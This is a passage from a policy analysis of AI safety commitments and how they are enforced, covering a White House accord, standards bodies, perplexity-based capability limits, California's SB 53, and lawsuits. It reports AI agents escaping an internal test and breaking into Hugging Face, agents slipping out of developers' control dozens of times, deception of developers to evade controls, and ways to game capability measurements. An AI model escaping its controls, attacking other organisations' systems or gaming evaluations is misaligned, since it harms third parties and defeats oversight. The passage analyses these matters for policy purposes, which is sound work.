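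| Publication | Report on each important new model, including its safety tests | No duty to publish the auditors' findings |
| Future laws | Companies intend to keep the commitments until regulation covers the same ground | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

The accord is better on oversight than the 2023 commitments. In 2023, nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept their commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not score the signatories from public documents until 2025. In many cases, they could not tell whether a company had done nothing or had not disclosed what it did. An auditor with access to internal records could have settled many of these cases.

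The older commitments are better for everyone outside the companies. Wang and colleagues could divide them into 30 indicators and look for evidence of each. If they scored the accord the same way in February 2027, they could probably check whether each company had formed a team, hired an auditor, announced a roadmap, written standards and held a meeting. But a company could get all five points with a weak auditor and low standards. Every signatory of the older commitments got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, and hiring an auditor of the company's own choice looks about as easy.

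The chemical industry's experience also gives some reason for caution. Researchers found no clear benefit from adding outside auditors who certified management systems. The AI accord leaves room for better audits, because checking whether a control works is closer to measuring emissions than to reading a policy. The six companies could make this explicit by having auditors test the controls directly.

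### A standards body for the industry

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing a standards body modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator. The leading companies have held talks about creating such a body.

The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates stockbrokers and is funded by its members. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel firms that break the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. Above all, the law generally requires a brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a ruling can't resign and continue that business.

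An AI body built along those lines could fix several faults in the accord. It could set the same pass mark for every company, so that two companies whose monitors each catch 70 escapes out of 100 would both pass or both fail. It could also pay auditors from members' fees and assign them to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could update technical rules faster than Congress can.

A voluntary body would be much weaker than one with legal backing. If it told one of its six members to delay a model that would earn $500 million, that member would lose less by resigning than by waiting. The other five would then have to decide whether to keep obeying rules that no longer bound their rival. The chemical industry's code had the same weakness, whereas the nuclear operators' institute had the backing of a federal regulator.

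Smaller developers would object that if the largest companies write the standards, they may choose ones that suit their own products and budgets, and a start-up would have to pay for tests designed around another company's model. The private rulebook in August had already shown how this can happen. Giving seats to outside researchers and smaller companies would help, as would publishing the rules.

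### A limit on how capable models may become

The accord's four layers check how well a company controls its models, but they don't stop it from building one it can't control. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

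A shared limit addresses an objection Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause, that one careful company achieves little by stopping alone. If all the leading developers stop at the same level of ability, none of them falls behind the others. But they would have to agree on how to measure ability, and a proposed limit does not constrain anyone until someone specifies the number.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To calculate it, researchers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. They take the geometric mean of those probabilities and divide 1 by the result. If a model gave the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, 1/16, which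 is 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Perplexity has some appeal as a measure because it is a single number, requires no judgement about which answers are good, and generally falls as developers train models with more data and computing power. Developers could agree, for example, not to go below a perplexity of 4 on a particular set of texts until they have shown that their safeguards are ready.

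Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That kind of training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer could therefore keep its model's perplexity above the agreed limit while the model became more dangerous.

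A developer could easily game the number by making the model's predictions less confident during the measurement. If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4, its perplexity would rise from 4 to 6, even though its first choice for every word could stay the same. The developer could reverse the change in seconds. An outside team could prevent this by measuring the original model, but it would need access to unreleased models. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could do this if their contracts allowed it. They would still need other tests, such as measuring how often a model succeeds at real cyberattacks, to catch the abilities that perplexity misses.

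## Public promises that became legal duties

The White House accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Since 1 January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A developer can therefore be penalized for breaking commitments it largely chose itself, and this affects which commitments are worth making.

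### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must:

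- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a reason within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new model when it releases it;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company that violates its framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a forbidden false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes.

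According to the law firm Steptoe, the law also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if they suffer retaliation. These protections could matter more than the reporting duties. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had not delivered the promised computing power only because people familiar with the work talked to journalists, and people talk more readily when the law protects their jobs.

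Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and instead had to give the state confidential summaries. The amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

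Two of these changes look unfortunate after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Under the final text, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a break-in at another company if nobody was hurt.

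In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors. The request is weak evidence of the company's motives because it came a month after the break-in, when OpenAI had a strong reason to look responsible.

### The incentive to promise less

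A penalty for breaking promises can make those promises more informative. Suppose a company earns $2 million in goodwill by making a firm promise to wait for outside testers before each release. A careful company sees a 10% chance that it will later want to break the promise, and a careless one sees a 20% chance. If a breach costs $5 million in bad press, the promise costs the two companies $500,000 and $1 million on average, so both make the promise. If legal trouble raises the cost of a breach to $15 million, the averages rise to $1.5 million and $3 million, and only the careful company still gains by promising.

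But companies can also make a vaguer promise. Suppose a promise to "consider" waiting earns $800,000 in goodwill and is practically impossible to break. Before the law took effect, both companies did better with the firm promise, which left them $1.5 million and $1 million ahead. Under the law, the firm promise leaves even the careful company only $500,000 ahead, so both switch to the vague one. Customers then have a weaker promise and can't tell the companies apart.

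SB 53 limits this retreat by listing subjects that every framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights. A company can still set its thresholds high, qualify its duties, and change both later. Since it has 30 days to publish a change, it could apparently loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and explain the change four weeks later.

Anthropic responded to the new legal risk by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, and in February 2026 it called that policy "our voluntary framework". It also wrote that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but was not designed to be comprehensive.

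The split is reasonable because Anthropic's lawyers would want easier goals if the company could be fined for missing one in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The disadvantage is that California probably can't enforce the better-known document as a framework. For customers who want to know which broken promises can lead to a fine, the compliance framework is the best place to start.

SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic can probably miss a Roadmap goal without a fine under SB 53, but falsely claiming to have met it would be a much bigger legal risk.

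### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

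OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone on long tasks. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

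California does not appear to have announced any decision on the allegation. The Midas Project can't take it to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek a fine. The dispute therefore ended much as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro did, with the two sides reading a text differently and no ruling on which reading was right, although this time the attorney general had the power to seek one.

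OpenAI's reply also shows how ambiguous wording can protect the company that wrote it. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are more reluctant to impose a penalty when a rule is unclear. A developer with an unclear framework might therefore be safer than one that writes a precise framework and violates it once. Lawmakers could fix this by making the stricter reading of any unclear passage binding.

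### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A company operating in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline.

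Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The governor signed the law in July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

The value of the audits will depend on the standard auditors use. The obvious one is the company's own framework, but then a company with vague or low targets could pass while one with stricter targets failed, as under the White House accord. That would add to the pressure on companies to promise less, unless the state or an industry body also set a minimum.

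The other difficulty is keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit. Illinois has until 2028 to address this, and assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would be easier now than after each company has a preferred auditor.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union instead gave companies a reason to sign a code of practice. Its AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose models, whether or not the provider has promised anything. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to explain how providers could meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

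A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show this another way and can expect more questions, so even a company that doesn't care about its reputation has a reason to sign. Signing is easier for a company that already has the tests and documents the code requires. Under the safety chapter, signatories adopt a framework, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators assess their models. They send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, which sees more than the public does.

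Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades suggest that Meta was not the least careful of these companies, despite its refusal. Meta got a D+, while xAI and Mistral both got an F. Meta's view of the legal risk explains the refusal better than carelessness does, and the Act still applies to Meta.

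Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't appear to have fined any provider in the first four months. When it sets a fine, it must consider commitments the provider made under the code, so signing could reduce the fine.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

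Older consumer laws can also apply to safety promises a company makes in any public statement, not just in a required framework. The Federal Trade Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. California's Unfair Competition Law similarly prohibits claims that are likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

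How specific a claim is makes a large difference. Three invented statements by an AI company illustrate this:

- **"We care deeply about safety."** Courts usually dismiss this as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.
- **"We monitor every agent we test."** This is a factual claim. If the monitors were off in some tests, it was false, even if the person who wrote it believed it.
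- **"We will pause if our safeguards fall behind."** Breaking this promise later does not by itself make it deceptive. A plaintiff would have a much better case with evidence that the company already doubted, when it made the promise, that it would keep it.

Consumer law therefore gives companies another reason to prefer vague statements. It also covers companies that confidently describe safeguards they never switched on, a case SB 53 handles badly.

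### California's suit against OpenAI

California accuses OpenAI of roughly that. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

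Bonta uses OpenAI's own statements in two ways. First, he treats them as reassurances that turned out to be false. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta argues that this misled customers and the public because the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In its report on the incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had not used its existing monitors on the tests in question, which supports his argument.

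OpenAI's public statements also serve as evidence of what it knew. According to the complaint, the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could foresee that dangerous models in a flawed test environment might attack someone. Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts".

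No court has ruled on these claims. To win on deception, Bonta will probably have to show that OpenAI's assurances covered internal tests of this kind, and OpenAI may reply that customers were interested in the finished product. The nuisance claim avoids that question because it concerns the danger OpenAI created, whatever it told people. Pointing out that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI's reputation, but it does little to answer a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

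### Other suits, and warnings as evidence

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, had sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. It brought claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's law against unauthorised access to computers, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and LASST argues that responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing such break-ins. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

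LASST also cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies called on organisations to make cyber defence an urgent priority. OpenAI presumably meant the letter as a public service, but LASST treats it as evidence that the company expects everyone else to pay for protection against its experiments. OpenAI can't simply blame the agents, because a California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

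LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, asking a court to halt the development of new models. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the groups' lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

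Another plaintiff wants a court to enforce OpenAI's promises directly. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case asks for a pause until OpenAI carries out its published safety framework and restores its commitment of "20 percent of resources" to safety research. The original pledge covered only computing power, and its wording is ambiguous, so a court would have to decide what it required before enforcing it.

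Other state cases concern ChatGPT itself. Florida sued in June, alleging that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. These claims may be easier to prove than those about internal testing, because the people who saw the marketing also used the product.

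If plaintiffs can use a company's warnings against it, lawyers may advise executives to stop issuing warnings. The public would lose information, and a company that had quietly ignored a risk might be safer in court than one that had studied it. This objection applies less to Bonta's case than to the advocacy groups', because his combines the warnings with specific failures, such as missed signs that the agents had escaped. If a judge required both, companies would remain fairly free to describe dangers they were dealing with.

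### Anthropic's prospectus

American securities law punishes companies that sell shares to the public for leaving out important risks. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before its stock market listing, contains 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

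The prospectus is very different in tone from Anthropic's announcements. When Anthropic told customers about its ISO 42001 certificate, it spoke of a "strong commitment to AI safety". In the prospectus, it told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, and that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond what insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a company can intend to put safety first and still warn investors that doing so might cost them money.

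Careful and careless companies both list many risks in a prospectus, because listing a risk takes little effort and gives the company a defence if investors later sue. A long list is therefore neither a confession nor a sign of unusual honesty. Statements about what has already happened are more informative. In a 2021 case about a data leak at Google, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. An AI company whose models have already entered other organisations' systems could therefore mislead investors by writing only that this might happen.

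Anthropic declared in an amended version of the filing that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The declaration carries some weight because a false statement there would have exposed the company to claims from everyone who bought its shares.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but risks to everyone else only briefly. The objection is sound, though it applies to securities law as much as to Anthropic. The company's Risk Reports are the closest thing the public has to a prospectus, but a member of the public who relied on one would find it much harder to sue over an error than a shareholder who relied on the filing would.

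### Does $1 million deter anyone?

Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached roughly $47 billion by early May 2026, according to Particle News. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. In the first section's example, a company weighs the $40 million it would earn by releasing a model early against the expected penalty. Neither a single $1 million fine nor the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would deter that company, even if detection were certain.

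The table applies the same $40 million example to other penalties, assuming a company with $47 billion in yearly turnover. The last row assumes that investors bought $81 billion of shares, as they did in Anthropic's offering, and that the shares fell 10% when a safety statement was revealed to be false.

| Source of the penalty | Possible loss | What it would take to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
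| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | More than 40 violations, all certain to be discovered |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Up to $2,500 per violation | More than 16,000 violations, all certain to be discovered |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover, or $1.4 billion | About a 3% chance of paying the maximum |
| Investors' claims over a prospectus | Up to $8.1 billion | About a 0.5% chance of paying in full |

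The smallest penalty in the table may cost a company more in total than the one above it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, this cost Johnson & Johnson $302 million at $1,250 per violation. A safety claim on a website with millions of visitors could therefore lead to a very large penalty, though a judge would have wide discretion over how to count violations. Under SB 53, by contrast, releasing one model in breach of one rule might count as a single violation.

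The protection in the investors' row is weaker than it looks because shareholders can claim only if the share price falls. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay for safety. If they also rose after a reckless but profitable release, investors would have no loss to recover.

SB 53 can still deter companies in ways other than the fine. If a court found that a company had broken its own framework, the company could not dismiss the finding as a critic's opinion, and hospitals or public agencies might cancel contracts because of it. Court orders could cost even more. Bonta has asked a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops models, and an order that delayed its largest training run for a month would probably cost OpenAI far more than any fine SB 53 allows.
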